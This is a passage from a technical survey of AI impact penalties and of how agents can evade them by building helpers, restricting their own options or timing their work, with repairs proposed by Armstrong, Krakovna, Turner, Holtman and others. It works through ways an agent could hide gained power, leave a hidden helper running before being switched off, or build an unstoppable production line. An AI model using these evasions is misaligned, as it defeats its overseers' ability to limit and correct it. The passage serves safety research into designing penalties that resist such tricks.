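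With a non-indexical penalty, the measure of distance is independent of the agent as well. Twenty billion questions refers to air pressures and share prices, and contains no term for who changed them. Suppose the designers track a single quantity, whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down. If the AI never comes on, the exchange closes up with probability 0.3. If the AI comes on and trades, the probability is 0.9, and the impact is

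$$|0.9 - 0.3| = 0.6.$$

Suppose the AI builds a helper and leaves the trading to it. The probability given that the AI is switched on is still 0.9, because the AI expects its helper to succeed, and the impact is still 0.6. Both figures are the same whether the helper obeys the AI's orders or works independently.

The penalty also gives the AI a reason to build a careful helper, since whatever the helper disturbs adds to the AI's penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein considered a similar argument about an AI that rewrites itself, which is that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future copies are too. They didn't find this fully reassuring, because the AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, and a careless definition might let it change the penalty by changing the part of itself that makes those estimates. An AI that had already corrupted its estimates could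 build a harmful helper and expect no harm from it, though the helper isn't the source of that problem.

An AI might place a helper so far away that nothing the helper did there would affect the tracked quantities. Armstrong acknowledged this loophole but thought it had little to do with helpers, because the AI would have just as much reason to go there itself.

The result also relies on the helper existing because of the agent, so that the baseline world doesn't contain it. This condition fails when people build two AIs separately, and Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately used that difference. In their example, an asteroid is approaching, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied the right coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to supply them, because saving the Earth is a large impact. They imagine two AIs instead, Alice and Bob. Alice's goal is to give the correct $x$-coordinate,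 and her penalty covers only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the $y$-coordinate, so the laser misses and her answer changes nothing important. Bob's penalty likewise covers only the worlds in which Alice is off, so he gives the correct $y$-coordinate. The laser hits the asteroid because both AIs are in fact on.

Each AI satisfies a non-indexical penalty, but together the two have an enormous effect. The designers intend that effect here, and the scheme works only while neither AI can observe that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein also worried about the unintended case, in which a series of low-impact AIs has a large combined impact. They suggested making the AIs indifferent to one another's outputs, but called this a patch and wanted a proof that no similar problems remained.

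### Excess power

An indexical penalty under the inaction baseline lies between these cases. The agent can't control the baseline state, but the distance from it depends on what the agent can do, which a helper can affect. Armstrong compared what the agent can do with what the agent and its helper could do together.

Take an auxiliary goal $k$ and write $v_k(s,[\pi_A,\pi_H])$ for the score on that goal, starting from state $s$, when the agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the helper follows policy $\pi_H$. The helper has a program $\sigma$ that fixes its response to each policy the agent might adopt, so if the agent follows $\pi_A$, the helper follows $\sigma(\pi_A)$. Let $V_k(s'_t)$ be the best score the agent could get in the baseline, where it has no helper. The excess power of the agent is then

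$$P^{A}_k = \max_{\pi_A}\, v_k\bigl(s_t,[\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)]\bigr) - V_k(s'_t).$$

This is how far the agent could exceed the baseline if it pursued goal $k$ and the helper responded as its program requires. The excess power of the pair is

$$P^{A,H}_k = \max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_H}\, v_k\bigl(s_t,[\pi_A,\pi_H]\bigr) - V_k(s'_t),$$

which is how far the two could exceed it if both wanted nothing else. The penalty measures the agent's excess power. Designers would prefer it to measure the pair's, but to write that down they would have to specify what counts as a helper, which Armstrong considers very hard.

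The pair's excess power is never the smaller of the two. Whatever the agent does, one of the policies open to the helper is the one its program prescribes, so the maximum over both policies includes everything in the maximum over the agent's policy alone. Hence

$$P^{A,H}_k \ge P^{A}_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The penalty is a weighted sum over the auxiliary goals,

$$D^{A} = \sum_k w_k\, f\bigl(P^{A}_k\bigr),$$

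where the weights $w_k$ are positive and $f$ converts excess power into a charge. Let $D^{A,H}$ be the same sum with the pair's excess power in it. If $D^{A,H} \le D^{A}$, then any limit on the agent's penalty also limits the penalty that the designers would have liked to impose on the pair. Armstrong says in that case that the penalty extends to the pair. Whether it does depends on $f$.

### Lost ability

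A penalty on lost ability uses $f(x) = \max(0,-x)$, which is zero when the agent has gained and grows as it loses. This function never increases as $x$ increases. Since the pair has at least as much excess power as the agent, its charge for each goal is at most the agent's, and adding up over the goals gives

$$D^{A,H} \le D^{A}.$$

Suppose the auxiliary goal is to open as many doors on the street as possible, and the household robot could have opened 5 if it had done nothing from the start. After some clumsy work by the robot and its helper, the robot could open only 3, counting whatever help the program allows, but the two could open 4 if both tried. The measured loss is $5-3 = 2$ and the real loss is $5-4 = 1$. The penalty overstates the damage, which is safe. If the designers set the penalty so that the robot won't accept a measured loss of more than 2, the real loss can't exceed 2 either.

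The robot therefore gains nothing by having a helper break things for it. If the helper smashes a vase that neither of them can repair, the robot can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole, just as if it had smashed the vase itself. This half of the result surprised Armstrong, who hadn't expected any restriction on losing power to work against helpers.

### Gained ability

A penalty on gained ability uses $f(x) = \max(0,x)$, which grows with excess power. Because the agent alone can do no more than the agent and helper together, measuring only the agent's power can understate the gain. Suppose again that the robot could have opened 5 doors in the baseline, and that it can open 5 now. Its helper is a lock-forcing machine programmed to stand aside whenever the robot tries to open doors. If the two worked together, they could open 50. The measured gain is $5-5=0$, but the real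 gain is $50-5=45$.

Part of the restriction survives. Let $\pi_A$ now be the policy that the robot actually follows. The robot's best policy for opening doors must do at least as well at opening doors as its actual policy does, so

$$v_k\bigl(s_t,[\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)]\bigr) - V_k(s'_t) \;\le\; P^{A}_k.$$

The left side is what the pair will actually achieve, relative to the baseline. If the robot keeps its measured gain at 0, the two together can't open more than 5 doors. If they were going to open 8, the robot's measured gain would be at least 3, because the robot would already count as achieving 8 by carrying on as it was.

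But the carpet cleaner is behind a single locked door, so that is the only one the robot needs to open. The designers included this auxiliary goal to keep the robot from acquiring the means to open other people's doors, but the robot and its helper can now open 50. In the corridor, the helper is allowed to gain the power to teleport as long as it doesn't use that power to put the robot on the red button.

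With attainable utility, the robot must also avoid a measured loss, and Armstrong describes how the helper can keep the measured value exactly constant. The helper cripples the robot, with the robot's cooperation, until it can only do nothing or ask the helper to advance one of the auxiliary goals. The helper must then meet two conditions on every later turn.

- If the robot does nothing, the helper's own work never scores more on an auxiliary goal than the baseline value.
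- If the robot asks for an auxiliary goal, the helper is able to score at least the baseline value on it.

In the example, the helper opens one door for the carpet cleaner and would open exactly 5 if the robot asked. The robot never asks, but asking is its best policy for opening doors. That policy is worth 5, and the robot's excess power is 0, so it receives no penalty.

This requires more of the helper than the stepwise baseline does, where it needs to behave for only one turn. The inaction baseline keeps developing without the agent, and the helper has to match it for as long as the penalty applies. The helper also can't meet the second condition until it is strong enough, so the robot may incur penalties in the meantime. Armstrong nevertheless thought it quite likely that an agent could escape the attainable utility penalty in this way. A helper can grow very powerful without noticeably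 raising most auxiliary scores, and it can then control those scores directly.

How well the surviving limit on actual scores constrains the helper therefore depends on what the auxiliary goals reward. The limit resembles twenty billion questions, but Armstrong and Levinstein wanted billions of varied quantities so that any expansion by the AI would disturb some of them. Designers instead choose auxiliary goals for attainable utility to represent things the agent might be able to do. If a goal rewards the robot only for opening a door itself, it doesn't limit how many doors the helper opens.

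Using helpers is only one way to create the gap between measured and real power. An agent can also restrict its own future actions, which an indexical penalty on gains rewards. Armstrong compared this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the sirens. Odysseus couldn't steer while he was tied up, but the ship still went where he wanted.

### The results side by side

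The full attainable utility penalty uses $f(x)=|x|$, which is the sum of the penalties for gains and losses. The results for each part still hold. The agent and its helper together can't become much weaker than the baseline at the auxiliary goals. They also can't actually score much above the baseline, but they can become far more capable of doing so. The following table combines Armstrong's two tables and gives the penalties in their usual forms.

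| Penalty | Can the agent build a helper without paying? | Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions (non-indexical) | Yes | Falls to zero | Unaffected |
| Relative reachability (indexical, counts losses) | Yes | Falls to zero | Extends to the pair |
| Attainable utility (indexical, counts gains and losses) | Probably | Falls to zero | Mostly neutralised: extends to the pair for losses, but for gains limits only what the pair actually does |

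The names in the left-hand column can mislead, because the last two rows differ under the inaction baseline only in their choice of $f$. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers can choose $f$ independently of the rest of the penalty. Relative reachability with $f(x)=|x|$, which counts gains as well as losses, would belong in the bottom row, and attainable utility that counts only losses would belong in the row above.

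Giving attainable utility one auxiliary reward for each state of the world, as a commenter on *Subagents and impact measures* suggested, would not solve the problem. It would then use the same list of goals as relative reachability, but it would still penalize gains, and a helper could still conceal them. According to another comment in the thread, the two methods formally have the same problem, since in both cases the agent and its helper together have more power than the penalty measures. This hidden power defeats the purpose of attainable utility, which is supposed to keep power low, but it does no harm to relative reachability, which is supposed to keep power high.

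Armstrong earlier gave a different reason for the result on relative reachability. In the post that Krakovna answered, he argued that the penalty under the inaction baseline is a distance between the current state and a state that doesn't depend on the agent, so helpers make no difference, as with twenty billion questions. In the mathematical appendix, published a few days later, he treated relative reachability as indexical, because a state counts as reachable only if this particular agent can reach it, and derived the result from $f$ penalizing only losses.

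The later reason is the right one. The earlier argument shows that the baseline state is independent of the agent, but it doesn't cover the distance. If it were enough, it would also protect attainable utility, since that penalty can use the same baseline state. Krakovna had expected this, but the example with 50 doors shows that attainable utility isn't protected.

Even where the penalty extends to the pair, it only guarantees that they keep their abilities. Naiff and Goel argue that gaining power is enough by itself to defeat a reachability penalty, because a very powerful agent can do drastic things and still reach every state it could reach before. A robot that can make a perfect copy of any vase could smash every vase in the house and incur little or no penalty. It doesn't need a helper for this, because relative reachability doesn't penalize it for becoming powerful. Naiff and Goel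 think gaining power also undermines twenty billion questions, but to a lesser extent.

Designers who try to solve the helper problem by counting only losses relative to the inaction baseline give up the protection that led Turner and colleagues to count gains. Suppose a factory robot expects its owners to switch it off and correct its goal, and hides to prevent this. Compared with being switched off, it has lost nothing and gained a great deal, so a penalty on losses doesn't discourage it from hiding, just as it didn't protect the off switch in Krakovna and colleagues' test.

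A penalty for gains in ability deters the robot from hiding, but a helper weakens that protection too. The robot can leave a helper running without its owners' knowledge, then let them switch the robot itself off, which reduces its abilities to exactly their baseline level.

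## Attempts to repair the penalty

Designers introduced rollouts to catch delayed effects, and a helper's actions after the robot has stopped moving are a delayed effect. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna argued that rollouts would catch helpers too if the designers chose the auxiliary rewards well. Later that month Turner proposed a different repair, which drops the auxiliary rewards and penalizes the agent for becoming better at its own task.

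### Rollouts and well-chosen auxiliary rewards

Suppose the household robot switches on its lock-forcing machine. The penalty compares two projections, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline. The machine is running only in the first.

Armstrong had left rollouts out of *Appendix* because the corridor is mostly static, so nothing happens while the robot idles. That stops being true once a helper is running. Even with rollouts, though, the helper escapes the penalty. Krakovna attributed this to the example giving the auxiliary reward only when the original robot is on the red button, and to the helper never going there.

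Suppose instead that any robot on the red button earned the reward, and the helper went and stood on it. The helper starts three turns away, so in the first projection the auxiliary value is 7.29, then 8.1, then 9, then 10 for as long as the helper stays. In the second projection it remains at 7.29. At a discount of 0.9, the weighted average of the first series is 9.48, so switching on the helper incurs a penalty of about 2.19, more than twice what the blue button is worth.

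Krakovna concluded that an agent can escape the penalty only by building helpers that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, and that designers can make such helpers rare. For example, they could reward every state except the one the world was in before the agent built anything. A working helper must leave that state at least once and so earn a reward, whereas an idle agent stays in it if the world doesn't change on its own.

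This reward detects the helper, but it also detects every other change. Suppose it gives the robot 1 for each turn outside the original state. In the original state, the robot gets nothing now but could leave on the next turn, for a total of 9. In any other state, it could collect 10. The difference is 1 whether a helper has broken into a house or the robot has moved a chair. On a street where people come and go, the world leaves its original state without the robot's involvement, so the reward no longer distinguishes the two projections.

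In the same thread, Armstrong doubted that anyone could say in general what counts as a helper. He also pointed out that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into something close to an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the helper. The earlier results for that baseline then apply, so the penalty limits what the helper does but not how powerful it becomes.

He also replied, as he does about the building steps, that the penalty for the helper has to be larger than the penalty for other ways of doing the job. Suppose the robot would incur a total penalty of 0.5 by fetching something itself and 0.3 by building a helper to fetch it. The designers want the errand done, so they set the scaling factor low enough for the robot to accept 0.5, and the robot then builds the helper.

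Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and gave a reason it might favor the helper. On a winding road, a stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize every turn of the wheel, because doing nothing is projected to end in a crash. An agent that hands the driving to a helper avoids these repeated penalties. Krakovna considered this a general fault of idle rollouts that needed fixing.

Lindner and colleagues describe a case with the same structure. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot means to close the door, but in the rollout it idles after opening it, so it is penalized for the broken vase whether or not it later closes the door. If a helper runs the same errand, the rollout includes the helper opening the door and closing it again while the robot idles, so the vase survives. Idle rollouts therefore overstate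 the impact of the robot's own actions but not of those it delegates.

### A hypothetical the helper can recognize

In *(In)action rollouts* (2020), Armstrong argued that a suitably programmed helper could also keep the penalty for its own creation at zero. Let $\tilde{s}_{t+\tau}$ be the state that $\tau$ turns of the rollout policy lead to from the actual state, and $\tilde{s}'_{t+\tau}$ the same from the baseline. If $V_k$ is the best score the agent could get on auxiliary goal $k$, the penalty is

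$$\sum_k w_k\, f\Bigl(\sum_{\tau} \gamma^{\tau}\bigl[V_k(\tilde{s}_{t+\tau}) - V_k(\tilde{s}'_{t+\tau})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Each $V_k(\tilde{s}_{t+\tau})$ describes an agent that idles for $\tau$ turns and then pursues only goal $k$. The real agent will never do this, since it intends to idle forever. Armstrong assumes that the helper knows which policy the agent is following. The helper makes the two sums agree if the agent is following one of the hypothetical policies, and gets on with the task if the agent is following its real policy.

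Krakovna found the proposal hard to follow and asked for a worked example using the corridor. She doubted that a helper could match the baseline for every goal and every delay "unless it does nothing". She also did not see how the proposal answered her earlier point about helpers that achieve an auxiliary reward.

Armstrong agreed that he should redo the argument with examples. In the meantime, he answered that the helper has to match the values only in the hypothetical case, so much depends on how early it can recognize that case. A helper that recognizes it immediately has one goal to deal with, while one that has to wait $\tau$ turns must keep its power over many goals until then. I think the argument needs to go further than this.

 

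Krakovna noted that a helper that did nothing would match every value. The helper can do nothing in the rollout and act only in the real world, which the rollout doesn't describe. The same reasoning applies to helpers that achieve an auxiliary reward, provided they achieve it only outside the rollout.

Whether the helper can tell the cases apart at the outset depends on how the designers define the hypothetical. The helper might know the agent's whole plan, or only that the agent is idling for now. If it knows only that the agent is idling, Armstrong suggested, the agent could signal with a tiny action that never occurs in the rollout. But the penalty also applies on the turn of the signal. If one signal released the helper permanently, the projection with the signal would include all of the helper's later work, and the projection without it would include none. So the helper would have to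 treat each signal as permission for a single turn, and be able to offset that turn's work if no further signal came. A helper that can read the agent's program avoids this difficulty.

Armstrong also considered a stricter penalty, which applies $f$ to each projected turn separately:

$$\sum_k w_k \sum_{\tau} \gamma^{\tau} f\bigl(V_k(\tilde{s}_{t+\tau}) - V_k(\tilde{s}'_{t+\tau})\bigr).$$

Under the original formula, a helper can lower the agent's prospects early in the projection and raise them later, so that the totals agree. Under the stricter formula, the decrease and increase no longer cancel, and the helper must behave as it would under an inaction baseline. According to Armstrong, this constraint lasts only until the helper learns that the agent has departed from the rollout policy.

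Changing the rollout policy doesn't obviously help. Lindner and colleagues want to replace idling in the rollout because a robot that jumps can't plan its landing if the rollout assumes it will do nothing in mid-air. But if the rollout policy begins with a fixed action other than idling, idling becomes the signal and incurs no penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the agent's current policy. An agent whose policy is to build a helper will build it in both projections, one turn later in the baseline, so the penalty measures only the effect of a short delay.

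### Penalizing growth in the agent's own goal

Turner started with the auxiliary reward for staying switched on. He thought it was a good proxy for power because gathering resources and avoiding deactivation both make survival easier. But a helper like Armstrong's could keep the agent's measured prospects of survival constant while the agent gained power for its real task.

Turner's remedy was to use the task reward $R$ as the only auxiliary reward. An agent seeks power, he reasoned, in order to do better at its own goal, so a penalty on becoming better at that goal removes the motive. Behind this lies his "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which holds that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents reasons to seek power. The new penalty is

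$$\lambda\,\frac{\bigl|Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

This version penalizes the agent for doing its job. If a robot can press the blue button now for a reward of 1, waiting a turn makes the reward worth 0.9, so pressing it at once incurs a penalty of $0.1/0.9$, or 0.11 times $\lambda$. Turner therefore left out the immediate reward. Write $W(s,a)$ for the best score on the task that the agent can expect from the next turn onwards, if it takes action $a$ now. The penalty becomes

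$$\lambda\,\frac{\bigl|W(s,a) - W(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator still grows with the agent's power, which makes the penalty smaller just when it matters most. Turner thought that moving from 0.9 to 0.99 of the best possible score probably requires taking power away from people, whereas an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful. He replaced the denominator with the amount the agent loses by idling for a turn:

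$$\lambda\,\frac{\bigl|W(s,a) - W(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

If idling is already optimal, the denominator is zero and the agent simply idles. Finally, Turner saw no reason to penalize an agent for becoming worse at its own task, since many cautious plans involve just that. The last version counts only increases:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(W(s,a) - W(s,\varnothing),\,0\bigr)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

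One might object that the agent maximizes the task reward minus the penalty, not $R$ itself, so it could become better at the first without becoming better at the second. Turner answered with an upper bound. The penalty only ever subtracts, so in every state

$$V^*_R(s) \ge V^*_{\text{AUP}}(s),$$

where the right side is the best the agent can do once the penalty is included. If designers keep the left side low, the right side must be low too. A helper that held the agent's prospects on $R$ down would also hold back the task the agent wanted done, so the agent would have little reason to build one. Turner noted that the right side can still rise until it meets the left, but didn't think this a serious problem.

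### The off-switch test

Turner tested the last version in the grid world with the off switch, where the one-turn comparison had failed. Under the original penalty, the agent disabled the switch and finished the level for values of $\lambda$ up to 1. Finishing earns a reward of 1, but it also ends the level, which reduces the auxiliary values to zero and incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$. The plan is therefore worthwhile until $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Under the new penalty, the agent disabled the switch only for $\lambda$ up to 0.125, because following the best route to the finish now incurs a penalty, although finishing itself no longer does.

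The lower threshold gives designers more room, but the formula suggests a less encouraging reason for it. When an action brings no immediate reward and is the best one available, the fraction always equals $1/\gamma$. Take a robot three moves from the blue button, which pays 1 as the robot steps onto it. At a discount of 0.9, the task is worth 0.81 from there and 0.9 from one move nearer. The first step therefore incurs

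$$\lambda\,\frac{0.9 - 0.81}{0.81 - 0.729} = 1.11\,\lambda.$$

The second step incurs the same penalty, and so would disabling an off switch at the last possible moment. In that case the numerator covers the robot's whole future, but so does the denominator, apart from the discount. With a discount factor near 1, each step on the best route incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$, so a reward of 1 offsets about eight steps when $\lambda$ is 0.125. The threshold may depend more on the length of the route than on the switch.

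The same arithmetic makes long tasks hard to permit. The robot three moves from the button starts moving if $\lambda$ is below about 0.38, but from 30 moves away it starts only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.0045. Krakovna expected a problem of this sort. She thought that setting the task reward against a penalty on the same reward would produce an agent that either does nothing or maximizes the reward, depending on $\lambda$. She considered one grid world far from enough to show otherwise, and proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. Turner accepted that nobody had tested the method thoroughly.

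Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether an agent can pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah replied that this works only because people already have some grasp of what increasing capacity means. Even then, Shah was unsure whether repairing a broken machine, making people work longer hours or finding better steel would count. The formula can't settle such cases, since it treats all of them as ways of getting more paperclips later.

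### A helper finished one turn late

The upper bound doesn't keep the agent from building a helper, because the formula penalizes only the difference between acting and idling for one turn. Armstrong pointed out that a delay written into the helper's program makes that difference vanish here too. Turner credited this idea to a commenter called Ofer. The helper restrains the agent for one turn and then maximizes $R$ if it is finished on schedule, but maximizes $R$ at once if it is finished one turn late.

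In the corridor, building the helper takes 10 turns, and the helper needs three more to reach the blue button. If the robot finishes the helper on turn 10, the helper waits one turn and presses the button on turn 14. If the robot pauses once during construction, the helper is ready on turn 11 and also presses the button on turn 14. The button is worth $0.9^{14} = 0.229$ to the robot in both cases, so working on the helper never raises the robot's prospects above what they would be after a pause, and the numerator is zero on every turn. The wait lowers the button's value only slightly, from 0.254 to 0.229.

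Writing the wait into the program, where the robot can't easily delete it, makes the robot slightly worse at its task, but the last version of the penalty doesn't count losses.

The upper bound remains true throughout, but it gives no protection because $V^*_R$ already reflected the robot's potential power before the robot did anything. Shah made the related point that an optimal agent in a world without chance foresees everything, so its estimate of what it can achieve never changes as it carries out its plan, however much power the plan gives it. A penalty has to compare that estimate with a less informed baseline, such as a turn of idling, and the result depends heavily on the baseline chosen.

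Armstrong concluded that attainable utility fails whenever an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, and that helpers are just an especially clear illustration. The attainable value of a goal $k$ is a maximum over the policies open to the agent:

$$V^*_k(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi(s)} V^{\pi}_k(s).$$

When the agent restricts itself, it removes policies from $\Pi(s)$. This lowers the maximum but keeps the one policy the agent intends to follow. For example, a robot could fit itself with powerful new arms and a lock that releases them only for its task. Its measured ability to water flowers would not change, and it would not need a second machine.

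Basing the penalty on the agent's own goal limits this trick, because the maximum can't fall below what the agent will actually achieve. The robot therefore can't hide the arms from the penalty if it uses them for its task. But it can still make the timing trick work by arranging for one turn of work and one turn of idling to lead to equally good futures.

Turner basically agreed with this diagnosis and wondered whether some design would give the agent no reason to restrict itself. He remained fairly hopeful, because people had claimed to find fatal problems with attainable utility before, and most had come from design choices that could be fixed. But he conceded that none of his other improvements had solved this problem, which was some evidence that it was harder.

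### Side effects and trained systems

Even if the timing trick failed, a penalty on the agent's own goal would no longer serve the original purpose of impact penalties. When the household robot walks through the vase and breaks it, the robot's ability to carry boxes doesn't change, so the damage adds nothing to the penalty. Random auxiliary rewards happen to cover some of the outcomes people care about, but the task reward usually covers only the task.

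Krakovna thought that any good impact measure must be able to avoid side effects. She described an AI that earns its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks incurs a penalty because it makes the AI better at designing viruses. Letting a virus escape could kill most people, but it incurs no penalty because it doesn't improve the AI's ability to design them.

Turner agreed that the method would do poorly in SafeLife. He was concerned with superintelligent agents, and expected such an agent to spare vases as long as people had enough power over it to object. But Krakovna doubted the conjecture because an agent can cause a catastrophe without first gaining power, as the escaped virus shows. Turner later accepted that Shah and others had good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped, though he still thought the equations ruled out some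 loopholes.

In a note he later added to the proposal, Turner called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifications of goals, an assumption he had once made himself. He now thinks rewards during training strengthen some of the computations inside a system and weaken others, and the trained system needn't value reward at all. A network trained with an impact penalty might therefore never look for a loophole like Armstrong's, because it may not be trying to keep the penalty low. For the same reason, it might seek power even if the formula had no loopholes. Both the attack and the repairs apply most directly to agents that calculate and maximize the formula they are given.

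### Newer repairs

Few later methods address helpers directly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the stepwise baseline partly because it gives no penalty for inaction, but an idle robot with a helper exploits this same property. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures are usable only in relatively simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require states the agent can observe.

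Naiff and Goel describe a penalty from 2022 by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues that tracks features of the world, much as twenty billion questions does. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the actual features and the baseline on turn $t$. The agent's penalty on each turn is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$, and over $T$ turns the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\bigr) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0.$$

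Since $d_0$ is zero, the total penalty depends only on the final state, so a robot can open the front door and close it again without any lasting penalty. With an inaction baseline, the total also includes whatever a helper has done by turn $T$, even if the robot was idle. It does not include what a helper does from turn $T+1$ onward. The designers also still have to choose the features.

Naiff and Goel themselves suggest training a system on people's ratings of how much impact its actions have. Raters could label the construction of an autonomous machine as high-impact without needing a formula for power. Naiff and Goel warn that the system might instead learn to exploit errors in the ratings, and they call for studies of how often this happens.

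Nayebi gives low impact so much weight that no gain on the task can make up for a violation, which removes the need to balance the penalty against the task. This doesn't help if a helper has reduced the penalty to zero, because any weight times zero is zero. The scheme's stronger protection is its highest-ranked objective, which makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts, but the person has to understand what the agent proposes to build. A separate objective requires everything the agent says to be true, but the agent can satisfy it by saying nothing about the helper.

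Another approach measures people's power instead of the agent's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI whose objective is to increase humans' total power to pursue their own goals. The objective doesn't measure the AI's own abilities, so the AI can't satisfy it by crippling itself. But an impact penalty limits the AI's effects, while this objective rewards the AI for increasing human power, so the AI has a strong reason to build helpers that would increase it further.

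The paper says the AI might also have incentives to manipulate people's beliefs, redistribute power among them, or sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it. It would do these things only when they raise total human power, and the paper leaves open whether they are undesirable. The paper suggests an extra penalty to discourage the AI from lying to a person about how others are likely to behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the approach further, but its power measures still can't be calculated exactly in large world models. The 2026 paper calls for independent researchers to try to break the scheme.

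## Recognising helpers and binding them to the same limits

The repairs discussed so far are meant to detect a helper through its effect on the agent's own prospects. A designer could instead measure what the agent and its helpers can do together, or require every helper to obey the same limits as the agent. Both plans require a way to identify helpers.

### What makes something a helper

Suppose the household robot installs a thermostat that keeps the living room at 20 degrees, copies its program onto a second robot, hires a locksmith to open the house across the road, and sends instructions to an AI system that a delivery company was already running. One could count any of these as a helper if the robot built it, if it shares the robot's goal, or if it would act differently if the robot had a different goal. The result of the last test depends on when the robot's goal changes.

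| | Did the robot build it? | Does it share the robot's goal? | Would it act differently if the robot's goal had been different from the start? | Does it respond if the goal changes later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copied program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hired locksmith | No | No | Yes | Only if the robot cancels the job |
| Existing AI given instructions | No | Only while it follows them | Yes | Only if the robot sends new ones |

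If we count whatever the robot built as a helper, we miss the locksmith and the delivery company's AI, and we include every shelf the robot puts up. If we count whatever shares the robot's goal, we still miss the locksmith, who only wants a fee, and we include an identical robot that the factory sold to a family in another city. We identify all four helpers only when we consider what each would have done if the robot had had a different goal from the start. But this test also counts the burglar who heard the weather report, because a robot with another goal might not have given one. It also counts the robot's owner, who would call the manufacturer if the robot took up a strange new goal.

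Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned a similar idea into a formal test, though for agents in general and not for helpers. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that chooses right finds it with probability

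$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and a mouse that chooses left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that knows this changes direction. A clockwork toy that always runs right does not, so it isn't an agent. The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* work back from many such experiments to a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are the objectives they serve.

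An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most trained reinforcement learning policies the same way, because these stop adapting once training ends.

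By this definition, a lock-forcing machine with a fixed program isn't an agent on its own, but the robot and the machine together are one agent, which is the grouping a designer would want. But a machine that makes its own plans is an agent on its own, and the test can't show whose helper it is. An experimenter could change the robot's goal and watch whether the machine's policy changes, but the burglar's policy might change too. Someone also has to choose the variables and be able to set them, so the method can't detect a helper that nobody thought to include.

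The agent may not distinguish between these cases. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) models people, machines and falling apples alike as processes in a single world. The model makes no distinction between a machine that the agent steers with digital commands and a person it steers with messages over the internet.

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong called identifying helpers in general a very tricky unsolved problem and said he felt it was unsolvable. He was answering Krakovna's proposal to reward every state except the one the world was in before the agent built anything. Krakovna replied that her proposal doesn't require identifying helpers, only distinguishing that earlier state from all others.

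Krakovna is right that a penalty can respond to a helper without recognizing it. But her reward responds just as strongly to a chair that the robot has moved, and Armstrong thought it was impossible to distinguish the helper from the chair. Her answer also doesn't help a designer who wants helpers to obey limits, because those limits must specify who has to obey them.

### A production line that nobody can stop

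A corrigible agent lets authorized people switch it off or change its goals. Holtman works from a list of requirements for such agents, including that any helpers or successors they build must also obey shutdown commands.

In Holtman's toy world, an agent runs a factory that can build ten cars a turn. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, while each electric car always earns 1. People press the button after turn 6 unless the agent lobbies them to delay. An ordinary reward maximizer uses some of its capacity for this lobbying. Holtman's main correction compensates the agent for the reward it loses when people press the button. With this correction, the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button, and doesn't lobby.

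Suppose the agent can add a second line, run by a helper, that builds only petrol cars. Two versions of the helper cost the same, but one stops when the agent sends a signal and the other never stops. The ordinary maximizer builds the stoppable version because it foresees that the other would lose it 20 a turn after the press. The corrected agent is indifferent between them, because the correction that stopped it lobbying also removed its reason to care what the line does after the press.

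Holtman restores the preference with a penalty of 10,000 on any state in which an agent with the post-button goal could expect a total of less than 5. With the unstoppable line, such an agent would earn 10 a turn from electric cars and lose 20 a turn from the second line indefinitely, which is worth −100 at a discount factor of 0.9. With the stoppable line, the signal takes a turn to arrive, so the agent would lose 10 once and then earn 10 a turn, which is worth $-10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 80$. The agent with this penalty therefore builds only the stoppable line.

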